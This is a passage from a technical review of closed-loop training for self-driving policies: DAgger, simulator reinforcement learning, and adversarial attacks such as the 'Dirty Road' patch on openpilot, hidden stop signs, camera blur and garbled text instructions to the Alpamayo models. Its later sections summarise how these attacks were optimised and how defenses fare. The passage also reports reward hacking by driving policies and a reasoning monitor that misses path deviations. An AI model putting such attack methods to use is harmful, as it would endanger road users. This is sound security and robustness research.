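They then repeated the final training with one part missing at a time. Differences of less than about 0.02 could be chance.

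| Part left out | Change in AlpaSim score |
|---|---|
| States labeled by the teacher | −0.117 |
| Human recordings from displaced positions | −0.063 |
| States without a label | −0.008 |
| Clearance loss on the states without a label | −0.007 |

Most of the benefit disappeared without the teacher's labels. Unlabeled states raised the score of a policy with no teacher by 0.111, although they look useless in this table. Most of that gain disappeared when Gao and colleagues turned off the clearance loss. Besides reaching new states, the policy therefore needs some signal about what to do there, and a crude one can help when there is nothing better. The comparison between labeled and unlabeled states isn't quite fair, because there were 273,000 labeled states and only 41,000 unlabeled ones.

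The displaced recordings still mattered even though the policy could also learn from thousands of its own drives. Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because displacements add nearby alternatives around every recorded frame, while the rollouts contain only the places that some earlier policy visited. If so, recovery data and DAgger complement each other.

*LaWanle* measured how the same training affected turns at junctions. Unmodified openpilot passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. Training on human recordings raised this to 51%, and closed-loop training then raised it to 76%. The final policy also passed 56% of the turns on Odyssey, up from 11%, and 47% on HUGSIM, up from 3%, although no closed-loop training took place in those simulators.

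The speed layer raises the AlpaSim score but does not explain the turns. When Gao and colleagues removed it, the pass rate stayed about the same. When they removed the states labeled by the teacher, the policy lost 9 to 15 percentage points on each of the three benchmarks. This drop is the best evidence here that training on a policy's own states teaches a skill that carries over to other simulators. It does not explain all of the 25-point rise on AlpaSim. The closed-loop stage also ran for almost twice as many training steps as the first stage, and it included the states with only a clearance loss.

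### When the teacher knows too much

Suppose a parked truck hides a pedestrian in one case out of ten. A teacher that knows everyone's position drives past at 10 m/s in nine cases and stops in the tenth. All ten cases look the same to the student's camera. If training minimizes squared error, the student learns to pass every truck at 9 m/s. If it minimizes absolute error, as OPTED does for planned paths, the student learns to pass at 10 m/s. Further rounds of DAgger only add more contradictory labels, so ε_N never reaches zero.

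Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, measured how much this matters in CARLA. They started with PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that many researchers use as a teacher, and changed it to ignore pedestrians and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. The new expert also drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, brakes for nearby hazards without relying on their exact speeds, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns across their path. In the hidden pedestrian example, an expert like this brakes when the person comes into view, which a student can learn to do. It doesn't necessarily slow down for the truck in advance, though a cautious human might.

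Nguyen and colleagues also changed how the student receives its route. The old network added a single target point at the end of its calculation, and so tended to steer straight for that point. The new one receives three points and combines them with the camera information earlier. Driving scores changed on two CARLA benchmarks, Longest6 v2, which has routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive, which has routes of about 150 m.

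| | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Student of the original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Student of the restricted expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Route information added earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| Final student, with more data and sensors | 62 | 95.2 |
| The restricted expert itself | 73 | 96.8 |

The first step is the cleanest test because the network and the amount of data stayed the same, and the restricted expert drove as well as the original. The restricted expert's student still scored 50% higher than the original expert's student on the long routes, though their scores were almost the same on the short ones.

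The final student completed 86.8% of the Bench2Drive routes without a violation, compared with 96.6% for its expert. The gap was far larger in a town absent from its training data, where the student scored 4 on long routes and PDM-Lite scored 58.5. Adding recordings from that town raised the student's score to about 15. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to compounding errors and to the student's inability to return to its route. The student learned only from the expert's drives, and weakening its pull toward the target point made it stray from the route more often. They propose DAgger or reinforcement learning as the next step.

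*RoG-DAgger* combines a restricted view with states from the student's own driving. It also addresses errors made by the teacher, PDM-Lite. The paper reports that about 30% of the plans PDM-Lite recommended for the moments before a student's collision still ended in a crash. PDM-Lite mostly brakes along a fixed route, and sometimes there is no longer enough room to stop. The improved teacher also considers swerving, and a short simulation checks each plan before it becomes a label. Together, these changes raised the camera-based policy SimLingo's score on Longest6 v2 from 22 to 44, and its success rate on unfamiliar situations from 55% to 66%.

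OPTED's results suggest that much of the gap between teacher and student comes from what the student can see. In AlpaSim, the teacher scored 64.8%, and its two camera-based students scored 41.8% and 37.1%. In the experiment without images, where teacher and student received the same information, the teacher scored 93.3% and the student 93.0%. This student also output steering and acceleration directly, like its teacher. A student that output waypoints instead scored 87.8%, so the form of the output also accounts for some of the difference.

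VaVAM doesn't receive even the car's speed, which its teacher knows exactly. On highways it often planned a path for a slower car, and the car swerved as AlpaSim's controller tried to follow that path. When Da Col and colleagues limited the controller's combined braking and steering, the OPTED-trained VaVAM's score rose from 37.1 to 50.6. That 13.5-point gain is larger than OPTED's 11.9-point advantage over training on human recordings.

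A teacher can also rely on memory that the student lacks. Two of Da Col and colleagues' teachers based their actions partly on what had happened earlier in the drive. They scored higher than the teacher without memory, but their students drove only 66% and 56% as far between violations as the teachers did, compared with 90% for the student of the memoryless teacher. The students of the teachers with memory still scored higher on the benchmark's main measure, at about 97% against 93%. Which teacher is better depends on whether an engineer cares more about finishing the route or about the distance between violations.

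## Does reinforcement learning in a simulator remove the shift?

*Reinforcement learning* needs only a score for the policy's driving, whereas DAgger needs an expert that knows the right action in every state the policy reaches. The policy drives, usually in a simulator, while a program rewards or penalizes what happens, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. All the training data come from the policy's own driving, so inside the simulator the policy trains on the states it reaches. On the road, however, the images and the other drivers differ from the simulated ones.

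### From labels to rewards

The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* gives both objectives in a similar form. Behavior cloning solves

choose π to minimize the average of ℓ(a*, π(o)) over the recorded inputs o

where a* is the expert's action for that input. Reinforcement learning solves

choose π to maximize the average of R(τ) over rollouts τ driven by π

with R(τ) = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …

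Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The rollouts change with the policy, unlike the recorded inputs, so a small steering error lowers the score if it leads to a crash several seconds later.

Most of the systems below use an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). The policy gives each possible action a probability and picks one at random, which lets it try alternatives. A second network, the critic, estimates V(s), the total reward still to come from state s. After each step, PPO calculates how much better things went than the critic expected:

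δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

It then credits each action with the surprises that followed it:

A_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …

where λ is between 0 and 1. If γλ is 0.95 and the car hits a curb 20 steps after it began to drift, the surprise at the curb still counts 36% toward the action that started the drift. PPO makes actions with a positive A more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how far one round of updates can change the policy.

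A label shows the policy which way to steer. A reward carries much less information because it only measures how well things turned out, so the policy has to try many alternatives. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a small camera-based network both ways. To reach the same driving score, the network needed about 3,000 times as many simulated steps with rewards as with a teacher's labels, not counting the teacher's own training.

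### Learning from exact positions

Simulation needs less computation without camera images, so many developers give the policy the exact positions of lanes and road users instead. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator called GigaFlow that uses *self-play*, meaning that one policy controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian. Each road user has its own destination and weighting of the rewards, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. If one car drifts toward another, the other car can react.

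Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a single car among the simulator's own traffic. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes DriveRL, a policy that practices in scenes taken from nuPlan's recordings. All three policies are small, with 2 to 6 million parameters. The table gives their scores on nuPlan's closed-loop test:

| | GigaFlow | CaRL | DriveRL |
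|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated steps | Over 1 trillion | 500 million | About 52 billion |
| Graphics processors | 8, for under 10 days | 8 | 96, for 21 hours |
| Score with replayed traffic | – | 91.3 | 95.2 |
| Score with reactive traffic | 93.8 | 90.6 | 94.3 |

*DriveZero* lists higher scores for CaRL, 93.9 and 93.1, but the order stays the same. GigaFlow's policy did not train on any of nuPlan's maps or recordings.

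CaRL's score hardly changes when the other traffic reacts to the car. In the same tests by Jaeger and colleagues, the score of a planner trained by imitation fell from 89.6 to 82.7. This is good evidence that closed-loop training makes a policy more robust, although PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that involves no learning, scored higher than CaRL in both tests.

DriveRL also outscores a replay of the human driver, by 1.6 points with replayed traffic and 14 points with reactive traffic. The larger margin is weak evidence about human driving, because a replay can't respond to the traffic.

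In long simulations, GigaFlow's policy drove over 3 million km between incidents, while human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. This comparison also needs care, because every other road user in the simulations was the same policy, with settings that put safety first. On nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine of them to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who didn't react, and two to other road users who ran a red light.

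### Learning from rendered cameras

A policy trained on exact positions can't drive from camera images. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a camera-based policy. They built neural reconstructions from recordings of risky driving in dense traffic, and the policy drove through them while the other traffic repeated its recorded movements. The policy had already learned to drive by imitation, and further imitation training between rounds of reinforcement learning kept its driving close to a human's.

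The policy received penalties for hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, straying too far from the human's path, and pointing too far from the human's heading. On streets that were not in the training data, it collided about a third as often as policies trained by imitation.

Each of the four events also ended the rollout, because the reconstruction usually produces noisy images afterward. The policy could therefore practice recovering from its own small errors but not from large ones.

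In 2026, NVIDIA published a guide to AlpaGym, open-source software that connects training to the AlpaSim simulator. Its example policy, Alpamayo 1.5, has 10 billion parameters and is too large to train on a single graphics processor. The default algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same scene, so it needs no critic. The guide explains how to run the training but gives no evidence that it improves driving, and NVIDIA recommends that users test the trained policy on their own scenes.

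### When the reward pays for something else

A policy can collect rewards without driving well. Roach, an older reinforcement-learning planner for CARLA, receives a reward at every step for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Jaeger and colleagues found that some policies learned to keep waiting when the light turned green, because they would be rewarded again at the next red light. This looks like the inertia problem, but here the policy stays still because the reward encourages it to wait.

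CaRL's reward removes this incentive:

r_t = RC_t · p_1 · p_2 · … − T

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. Each p is 1 but drops when the car commits an offense such as speeding. T is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise, and any serious offense ends the drive. If speeding halves the reward, a car that covers 0.1% of the route while speeding earns 0.05. A waiting car earns nothing, and completing the whole route earns at most 100.

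The simpler reward gives less guidance, but it allowed much larger training runs. When each update averaged over 256 steps, Roach's reward led to a score of 34 on the CARLA benchmark Longest6 v2, compared with 21 for the simpler reward. With 1,024 steps per update, Roach's reward led to a score of 2 and the simpler reward to 38. Larger updates let many simulators run in parallel, and CaRL scored 64 after 300 million steps. The rule-based expert PDM-Lite, which also knows in advance what kind of emergency will occur, scored 73.

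Standing still can pay under other rewards too. NVIDIA's example for AlpaGym is

reward = progress − 10·collision − 5·off-road − 0.01·distance from the human's path

If a completed drive earns 1 for progress, then without the last term, a policy that collides in more than a tenth of its drives would score higher by not moving. The last term lowers the reward for waiting, because the human driver moves on. NVIDIA suggests starting with a simple reward like this and adding terms for the failures that appear in the simulated drives.

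Self-play doesn't prevent such problems. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies meant for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, that learned to exploit the reward at traffic-light stop lines and disregarded stop signs.

### Rewards without driving

Some methods use reinforcement learning but never let the policy drive. The policy sees a recorded frame and proposes several plans, a program scores each plan, and training makes the better ones more likely. The score often comes straight from a benchmark, such as NAVSIM's PDMS. The objective is then

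choose π to maximize the average of R(o, π(o)) over the recorded inputs o

This avoids penalizing safe plans that differ from the human's path, but the inputs still come from the human's driving, so the covariate shift remains.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that a combined score can also rise because the policy exploits an easy component. And if all the plans for a scene score similarly, as often happens in routine driving, the policy learns almost nothing from comparing them.

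### Passing the skill to a camera

In Xiaomi's system, DriveRL is also the privileged teacher of a camera-based student called DriveZero. For each recorded frame, DriveRL drives on from the exact positions, and its path becomes DriveZero's training label.

The student, DriveZero, never drives during training. DriveRL learned to recover from its own mistakes, but DriveZero trains only on camera images from places that human drivers reached. Xiaomi's comparison of labels on NAVSIM suggests that the teacher's skill alone adds little. A small version of the student scored 93.9 with human paths as labels and 93.6 with DriveRL's paths. It scored 94.4 when DriveRL's destination was also varied. A recording contains only one human path, while DriveRL can generate paths that go left, right or straight on from the same place.

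Adding 237,000 simulated scenes from SimScale, one of the sources of recovery data, helped the full-size student much more. Its score on the two-stage version of NAVSIM rose from 51.5 to 57.1, slightly above PDM-Closed's 56.6. The first-stage score fell by 1.8 points, but the second-stage score, which comes from displaced views, rose by 8.3. Its closed-loop score on HUGSIM rose from 39.4 to 46.6. The student also scored 95.3 on the original NAVSIM test, above the human driver's 94.8, but part of the network had trained to predict the components of that score.

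Rowe and colleagues let the student policy drive during training. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws other vehicles as boxes and lane lines as flat strips. On one graphics processor it renders about 50,000 images a second, roughly 1,000 times as many as HUGSIM. A teacher policy first learns by self-play over 25 billion steps, using exact positions. The student then controls all the cars, seeing only the simple drawings, and the teacher labels the states the student reaches, as in DAgger.

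To prepare the student for real cameras, Rowe and colleagues pair each real image with a drawing of the same scene. They freeze the planner and train the image-processing part until a real image produces nearly the same internal features as its drawing. They then tested several versions on HUGSIM:

| Training in the simple drawings | Adaptation to real images | HUGSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Features matched | 18.6 |
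| DAgger, student drives one car | Features matched | 30.1 |
| DAgger, student drives all cars | Features matched | 33.2 |
| DAgger, student drives all cars | Features not matched | 18.5 |
| DAgger, student drives all cars | Features not matched, planner not frozen | 15.8 |

This is the clearest comparison of the shift caused by the policy's own actions with the shift caused by a change in the images. Training on the student's own states added 11.5 points, and letting it drive the other cars added 3.1 more. Without feature matching, the student lost all of that gain. A policy can therefore learn to recover in a simulator and still fail to do so when the images change.

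A stronger version of the student, which chooses among 64 paths, scored 38.5, while the same network trained to imitate human recordings scored 35.7. In HUGSIM's most extreme scenarios, the student did worse, scoring 21.6 against 32.5. Rowe and colleagues explain that the imitating policy drives fast and sometimes outruns the vehicles that try to hit it, while the student yields and gets stuck. Across all HUGSIM scenarios, the imitating policy's average speed at collision was 5.3 m/s and the student's was 2.0 m/s.

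### What distorted images reveal

Drawings of boxes omit debris, weather and lighting. Images made from real recordings include them, but the images get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path. Goff and colleagues describe this problem in one of comma.ai's two simulators, which estimates the distance to every point in a recorded image and then redraws the points as seen from the car's new position. Errors in the estimated distances and surfaces hidden in the original image leave visible flaws in the new one. Reflections and headlights also look wrong, because the software moves surfaces without recalculating the light. The simulator usually works only within about 4 m of the recorded position.

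The errors also give the policy a shortcut. The image becomes more distorted as the car gets further from the recorded path, and Goff and colleagues found that the policy used this distortion to predict the correct action. For example, a smear beside a parked car can show that the simulated car has moved sideways. There is no smear on the road, so a policy that relied on it would lack that cue to steer back.

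LTF scores similarly on real and rendered images, which suggests that better rendering reduces the problem near the recorded path. That result doesn't cover larger displacements from the path, where a policy most needs to learn how to recover.

### Predicting the next view

A *world model* is a network that learns from recordings how the scene changes when the car moves, which avoids geometric redrawing. comma.ai's version generates the next image from the previous images and the car's next position and heading. Goff and colleagues trained it on up to 400,000 one-minute recordings, about 6,700 hours of driving. In 2024, Popov and colleagues at NVIDIA used a world model that predicts a compressed description of the next scene instead of an image. Waymo's World Model, from 2026, generates both camera and laser-scanner data.

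Small errors can compound in world models too, because each generated image becomes an input for the next one. To counter this, Goff and colleagues added noise to the earlier images in 30% of the training examples, so that the network learned to continue from imperfect images. This is similar to adding noise to an expert's steering.

A world model also has to move the view as far as the policy's command would move the car. Goff and colleagues tested this by commanding a smooth half-meter shift to one side over 25 steps, about 5 seconds. Across 1,500 rollouts, the generated view shifted by less than half a meter on average. A policy trained on such images could become tuned to a weaker steering response than a real car gives. The bicycle model can't correct this, because the error arises after it has calculated the car's position.

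comma.ai's policy learns from labels in this simulator, not from rewards. A related network sees a short piece of the recording from a few seconds later and plans a path from the car's current position to that future one. This gives the policy an example of how to recover, even where no human drove.

### Traffic that cooperates too much

The other road users can also differ from real ones. DriveRL trains its car among vehicles that replay their recorded movements or follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. A recorded vehicle that enters the scene late could appear on top of the car if the car has left the human driver's path. The simulator therefore adds late vehicles only while the car is within 5 m of the human's recorded position and about 20 degrees of the recorded heading. This prevents impossible collisions, but a car that falls more than 5 m behind the human may then practice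 on an unusually empty road.

In self-play, other vehicles react to the policy in every situation, but they are copies of the policy, so it learns to expect other drivers to behave as it does. The policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. If two copies have learned that the car on the left always gives way, they never collide with each other, but a human driver may not know the rule. *SPACeR* (2025) lists this divergence from human behavior among the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, and proposes rewarding driving that a model of human behavior considers likely.

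More training doesn't necessarily help. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies by self-play for up to 100 billion steps and tested them among copies of themselves and among rule-based vehicles. Longer training alone did not close the performance gap between the two settings. The paper considers GigaFlow's varied reward weightings a better solution because they expose the policy to many driving styles. GigaFlow's good results among rule-based vehicles in other simulators support this, but they don't show that it would do as well among human drivers.

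### Evidence from real roads

The GigaFlow and CaRL papers report results only from simulation and leave transfer to real cars to future work. Rowe and colleagues used real camera images but tested their policies only on benchmarks.

Xiaomi reports that a small fleet of its vehicles has driven with DriveRL in real traffic, including on a crowded city road. These cars used the teacher policy, not the camera-based student, and other software detected the surrounding vehicles and mapped the lanes. To prepare the policy for detection errors, the researchers had mixed the output of real onboard systems into its training and used self-play for the traffic. The evidence is Xiaomi's own account and a demonstration video, with no figures for distance, interventions or collisions.

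comma.ai has used policies trained in its two simulators in a real driver-assistance system, according to Goff and colleagues. This supports training on a policy's own simulated states, but not reinforcement learning in particular, because those policies learned from labels. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists a few other road tests, including one of RAD-2. The vehicles, sensors, situations and measures differ so much that the results can't show which kind of training works best on the road.

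## Can an attacker exploit the loop between steering and camera?

An attacker can cause a driving policy to make mistakes, for example with road markings that the network misreads. The loop between steering and camera makes this harder, because the car barely moves between two images and one misread image does almost no harm if the policy reads the next one correctly. But if the misreading continues, the loop helps the attacker. Each false command takes the car further off its line, and the errors add up quickly.

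### A third of a millimeter

The most detailed measurements come from an attack on the lane centering in comma.ai's openpilot. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested older versions, the newest from December 2019, in which a neural network located the lane lines and a controller steered the car along a path midway between them.

openpilot limits how fast the steering wheel can turn. On the cars in the study, the limit was 0.25 degrees per hundredth of a second, or 1.25 degrees between two camera images. Even if one misread image makes the controller ask for 90 degrees, a car at 45 mph moves at most 0.3 mm sideways before the next image arrives.

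The bicycle model gives nearly the same figure for a car with 2.7 m between its axles and front wheels that turn a fifteenth as far as the steering wheel. It also shows what happens if the misreading continues and the steering wheel keeps turning at the highest permitted rate. The sideways offset then grows with the cube of time:

| Misread images in a row | Time | Sideways offset |
|---|---|---|
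| 1 | 0.05 s | At most 0.3 mm |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 1 cm |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 9 cm |
| 20 | 1 s | 73 cm |

Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the reaction time they assumed for an average driver. A Toyota RAV4 has to move 0.735 m sideways to leave a highway lane and 0.285 m to leave a narrower lane on a local road. The steering limit makes a momentary error harmless, but it delays a sustained attack by only about a second.

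### Views that the attack itself creates

The attack used a patch that looked like a dirty road repair, with markings that made the detected lane lines bend to one side. Once the car starts to follow the false lines, its camera sees the patch from a new position and angle. The markings must still bend the detected lines in these new views, which a recording of normal driving does not contain.

Sato and colleagues assumed the attacker had the same model of car as the victim, full knowledge of its software and a recording of the road. They simulated the loop to predict what the camera would see as the car moved. openpilot computed a command from the current image, the bicycle model moved the car, and the software shifted and rotated the recorded road to match. An optimizer adjusted the markings until the simulated car left its lane. Shifting and rotating the image this way assumes flat ground,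 so it distorts parked cars but is accurate for lane lines and a patch. The procedure resembles closed-loop training, except that the policy stays fixed and the optimizer changes the road.

The researchers tested the attack in 80 simulated cases based on 40 recorded drives. They compared it with patches designed with the same objective but for a single image, using random shifts and rotations in place of the car's predicted motion. They also compared it with drawing false lane lines.

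| Length of the patch | Car's reaction predicted | Single image, random shifts | False lane lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

With the shortest patch, which gives the attack the least time to work, the two simpler methods almost never succeeded, while the method that predicted the car's reaction worked in two thirds of cases. This is good evidence that an attacker gains a lot by taking the loop into account. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of predicting the car's reaction, because the successful method also used a series of images. openpilot's network has a memory of earlier images, so a patch designed for one image might do worse even if the car never moved sideways.

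The prediction didn't have to be exact. Sato and colleagues had added random errors to the predicted position and heading while designing the patches. When they later disturbed the simulated car so that it averaged about a meter from its predicted position, the attack still succeeded in 95% of cases. Designing the patches for a range of plausible camera views probably matters more than predicting the exact view.

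### A simulator, a scale model and a real car

The researchers then placed a 70 m patch on two simulated roads, a highway with a concrete barrier and a local road with an oncoming truck. On each road, openpilot drove toward the patch ten times from each of 18 starting positions, some almost at the edge of the lane. The car hit the barrier or the truck every time.

In these runs, openpilot steered the car back toward the middle of the lane before the patch took effect. This correction probably helped the attack, because a stable lane keeper brings cars from different starting positions onto nearly the same line, so the attacker has fewer approaches to prepare for. In the tests on recorded drives, the car started only 6 or 7 m from the patch and had little room to correct itself. The attack succeeded in 98 to 100% of these cases when the car started at the center of the lane and in 88 to 94%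 when it started at the edges.

For a test on a real road, Sato and colleagues installed openpilot in a Toyota Camry and placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane. At 28 mph, the car hit the boxes in all ten drives with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The Camry's automatic emergency braking never engaged. Its forward collision warning sounded in five drives, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane departure warning never sounded because it used the same false lane lines.

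In these drives, the researchers fed openpilot false lane detections recorded in the simulator instead of placing a patch on the road, so the car's position had no effect on the detections. They tested a printed patch separately, on a 1:12 scale model of a road. There openpilot commanded 24.5 degrees of steering to the left, close to the predicted 23.4 degrees, but the steering didn't move the camera. The physical tests show that the camera can misread a printed patch and that a car follows false lane lines, but only the simulations included the full loop, in which steering changes what the camera sees.

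The attacked versions are also older than Goff and colleagues' policies, which were trained on their own simulated driving. So the results don't show whether closed-loop training makes a lane keeper harder to mislead.

### When a fooled detector changes nothing

Other attacks fool a detector in tests on single images but have no effect on the car's driving. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined published attacks that hide stop signs from a detector. They printed the altered signs, filmed them outdoors from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector missed them. They then made a complete driving system miss stop signs at the same rates in a simulator. The most effective attack hid the sign in 71% of images, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

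The car's forward motion helps protect it from an altered sign. As the car approaches, the sign fills more of the image and most of the attacks work less well. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to stop, and at distances of 15 to 20 m one of the detectors still found the altered sign in 90% of images. The driving system also keeps a detected sign in memory and drops it only after a certain number of consecutive misses, which is six in Baidu's Apollo system. If a detector misses the sign in 60% of images at random, the chance that it misses the sign in six given consecutive images is about 5%. At a miss rate of 10%, the chance is one in a million.

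The simulation may exaggerate this protection because it dropped each detection independently. Neighboring images are nearly identical, so real misses probably come in longer streaks. The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. From 35 mph, it needs about 20 m to stop at 6 m/s², but 36 m at a gentler 3.4 m/s², so it must detect the sign from farther away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. With gentle braking, one of the published attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's six-image memory and in 50% with a five-image memory.

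Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole system, focusing on the distances at which the car must decide to brake. This raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. The redesigned attack against the YOLOv5 detector caused violations in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph.

Fooling a detector can also cause collisions without such a redesign. An older attack that hides pedestrians led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version in 82%. The stop-sign result shows that a high miss rate need not change how the car drives, but it doesn't show that attacks on detectors are generally harmless. Like Sato and colleagues, Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the network in detail, and they did not test a complete real car.

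### Disturbing some of the images

An attacker without this knowledge can still disturb the camera. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) simulated three such disturbances in CARLA: the blur that sound waves can cause by disrupting a camera's stabilizer, colored stripes from electromagnetic interference, and small changes to the digital image that create ghost objects. None was designed to account for the car's reaction. The two policies tested, Transfuser and Interfuser, also use a laser scanner, which the disturbances did not affect.

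Blur had the clearest effect. A collision with another vehicle multiplies the CARLA driving score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7.

| Blurred images | Transfuser, score | Transfuser, distance from lane center | Interfuser, score | Interfuser, distance from lane center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.23 m | 74 | 0.14 m |
| 1 in 11 | 36 | 0.22 m | 70 | 0.19 m |
| 1 in 4 | 18 | 0.13 m | 26 | 0.10 m |
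| All | 0.1 | 1.47 m | 1.5 | 5.13 m |

When one image in four was blurred, both policies stayed as close to the lane center as they did without blur. The three clear images between blurred ones were apparently enough to correct the steering, as expected from the per-frame limit. But Transfuser had three collisions in that drive, so a policy can stay in its lane and still respond badly to other road users.

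The results for the other disturbances are too irregular to rank. Under the strongest electromagnetic interference, Transfuser hardly moved when every image was affected, but it scored a perfect 100 when one image in four was affected and 22 when one in eleven was. Interfuser scored higher in several disturbed drives than in the undisturbed one, where it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. All the tests used the same 1,130 m route, apparently with one drive per setting, and CARLA's traffic varies from run to run. The study shows that constant blur is disastrous for both policies, but it can't establish how much occasional interference affects them.

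### Garbled text and ordinary drift

Some newer policies also take text as input, which an attacker can corrupt. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, the NVIDIA policies that write out their reasoning before each plan. They left the camera images unchanged and garbled the text instructions with random capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters, as a faulty speech-recognition system might. In AlpaSim, they applied a new random corruption at every step.

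A simulated car drifts from the human's path even with clean text, so a large deviation doesn't prove that the attack worked. Teymoorianfard and colleagues therefore drove each of 50 scenes with clean and with garbled text and calculated the excess deviation at each step:

excess = distance from the human's position with garbled text − distance with clean text

An attack counted as successful if the average excess stayed above a threshold over consecutive steps. By this measure, garbled text changed the path in 72% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5.

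The subtraction removes drift that both drives share, but not random differences between them. An attack also counts as a success if the car drives worse for a while and better afterward. Comparing two clean drives of each scene would show how often the threshold is crossed by chance, and only the excess over that rate can be attributed to the attack.

Far fewer scenes ended in an accident. Garbled text led to about three or four more collisions for Alpamayo 1. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and some corruptions made it do so less often. Teymoorianfard and colleagues attribute the drop to an unstable starting point and don't count it as a safety benefit.

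Alpamayo 1.5, unlike Alpamayo 1, had reinforcement learning after its supervised training, and the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Its path and stated reasoning changed less often. But in tests on recorded scenes, where the attacker could try up to 100 corruptions, successful attacks on the path raised its predicted collision rate more, from zero to 10.7%, while Alpamayo 1's rose by 5.8 percentage points to 15.6%. Only about 22 of the 195 recorded scenes produced a successful attack on Alpamayo 1.5, so its collision rate is based on only a few predicted collisions. The two models may also differ in other ways that affect the comparison.

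Changes in the written reasoning correlated only weakly with changes in the car's path, so a monitor that checks only the reasoning would miss many of the deviations.

### What the defenses cost

The simplest defense is to filter the camera image before the network receives it. Sato and colleagues tried five filters against the road patch, including image compression, added noise and blurring. Strong filtering reduced the attack's success but also made openpilot leave its lane in normal driving. At settings that didn't harm normal driving, the patch still worked in 99 to 100% of cases. Checking the lane lines against a laser scanner or a detailed map might work better, but Sato and colleagues note that scanners are expensive for private cars and that a small error in the car's estimated position could set off false alarms.

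Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, accepted that the network would misread the patch and changed how the car responds. openpilot's confidence in its lane lines drops near the patch. When it falls below a threshold, their system runs the network 20 times on the same image with a random fifth of certain units switched off. The spread of the answers shows how uncertain the network is. The system then draws cautious lane boundaries that allow for this uncertainty, and combines the path between them with openpilot's own:

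path = (1 − c) · cautious path + c · openpilot's path

where c is the confidence. The system also brakes hard, and it can reuse the most confident of its last seven lane detections. Those cover only 0.35 seconds, so on a long patch the memory soon holds nothing but affected images.

In closed-loop simulation, the patch moved the original openpilot 0.8 to 1.2 m sideways and the modified version 0.1 to 0.4 m, a reduction of 55 to 91% that kept the car in its lane. The repeated calculations limit the system to about 20 images a second, which is just enough for openpilot. Hard braking may be the greater drawback, since faded lines or glare could also lower the network's confidence and trigger it, and a driver close behind might not stop in time. Jiao and colleagues used patches designed against the original openpilot. An attacker who knew about the defense could look for markings that mislead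 the network without lowering its confidence.

Sahu and colleagues built a separate detector, also called AD², that checks whether the images from three cameras agree with each other and with the previous set. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 undisturbed ones. Each check takes 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics processor, so the added computation is negligible.

False alarms could still be a problem. With no errors in 1,780 independent samples, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.17%, which at 20 checks a second would mean one false alarm every 30 seconds. Sahu and colleagues also tested the detector on the same three disturbances they trained it on, and did not test it against an attacker who tries to evade it. The detector would probably miss a road patch, since a patch is a real object that looks consistent from every camera. The researchers leave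 open what the car should do after an alarm, and an emergency stop is itself risky.

Garbled text is easier to repair than a misleading image. Teymoorianfard and colleagues convert the text to lower case, remove stray symbols and replace misspelled words with the closest match from a short list. On recorded scenes, this reduced the success rate of attacks on Alpamayo 1's overall reasoning from 84% to 43% and added almost no delay. These repairs don't protect against attacks through the camera or correctly spelled text with a different meaning.

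### Deliberate and accidental deviations

In the one-number model of error growth with ρ = 0.9, a car with 0.735 m to spare stays in its lane as long as the policy adds less than about 7 cm of error per step. Accidental errors are often smaller than that, and they largely cancel out if their direction varies. But an attacker can look for an input that produces a large error in the same direction in every image. The patch can also weaken the correction, because openpilot estimates the car's position in the lane from the same false lines.

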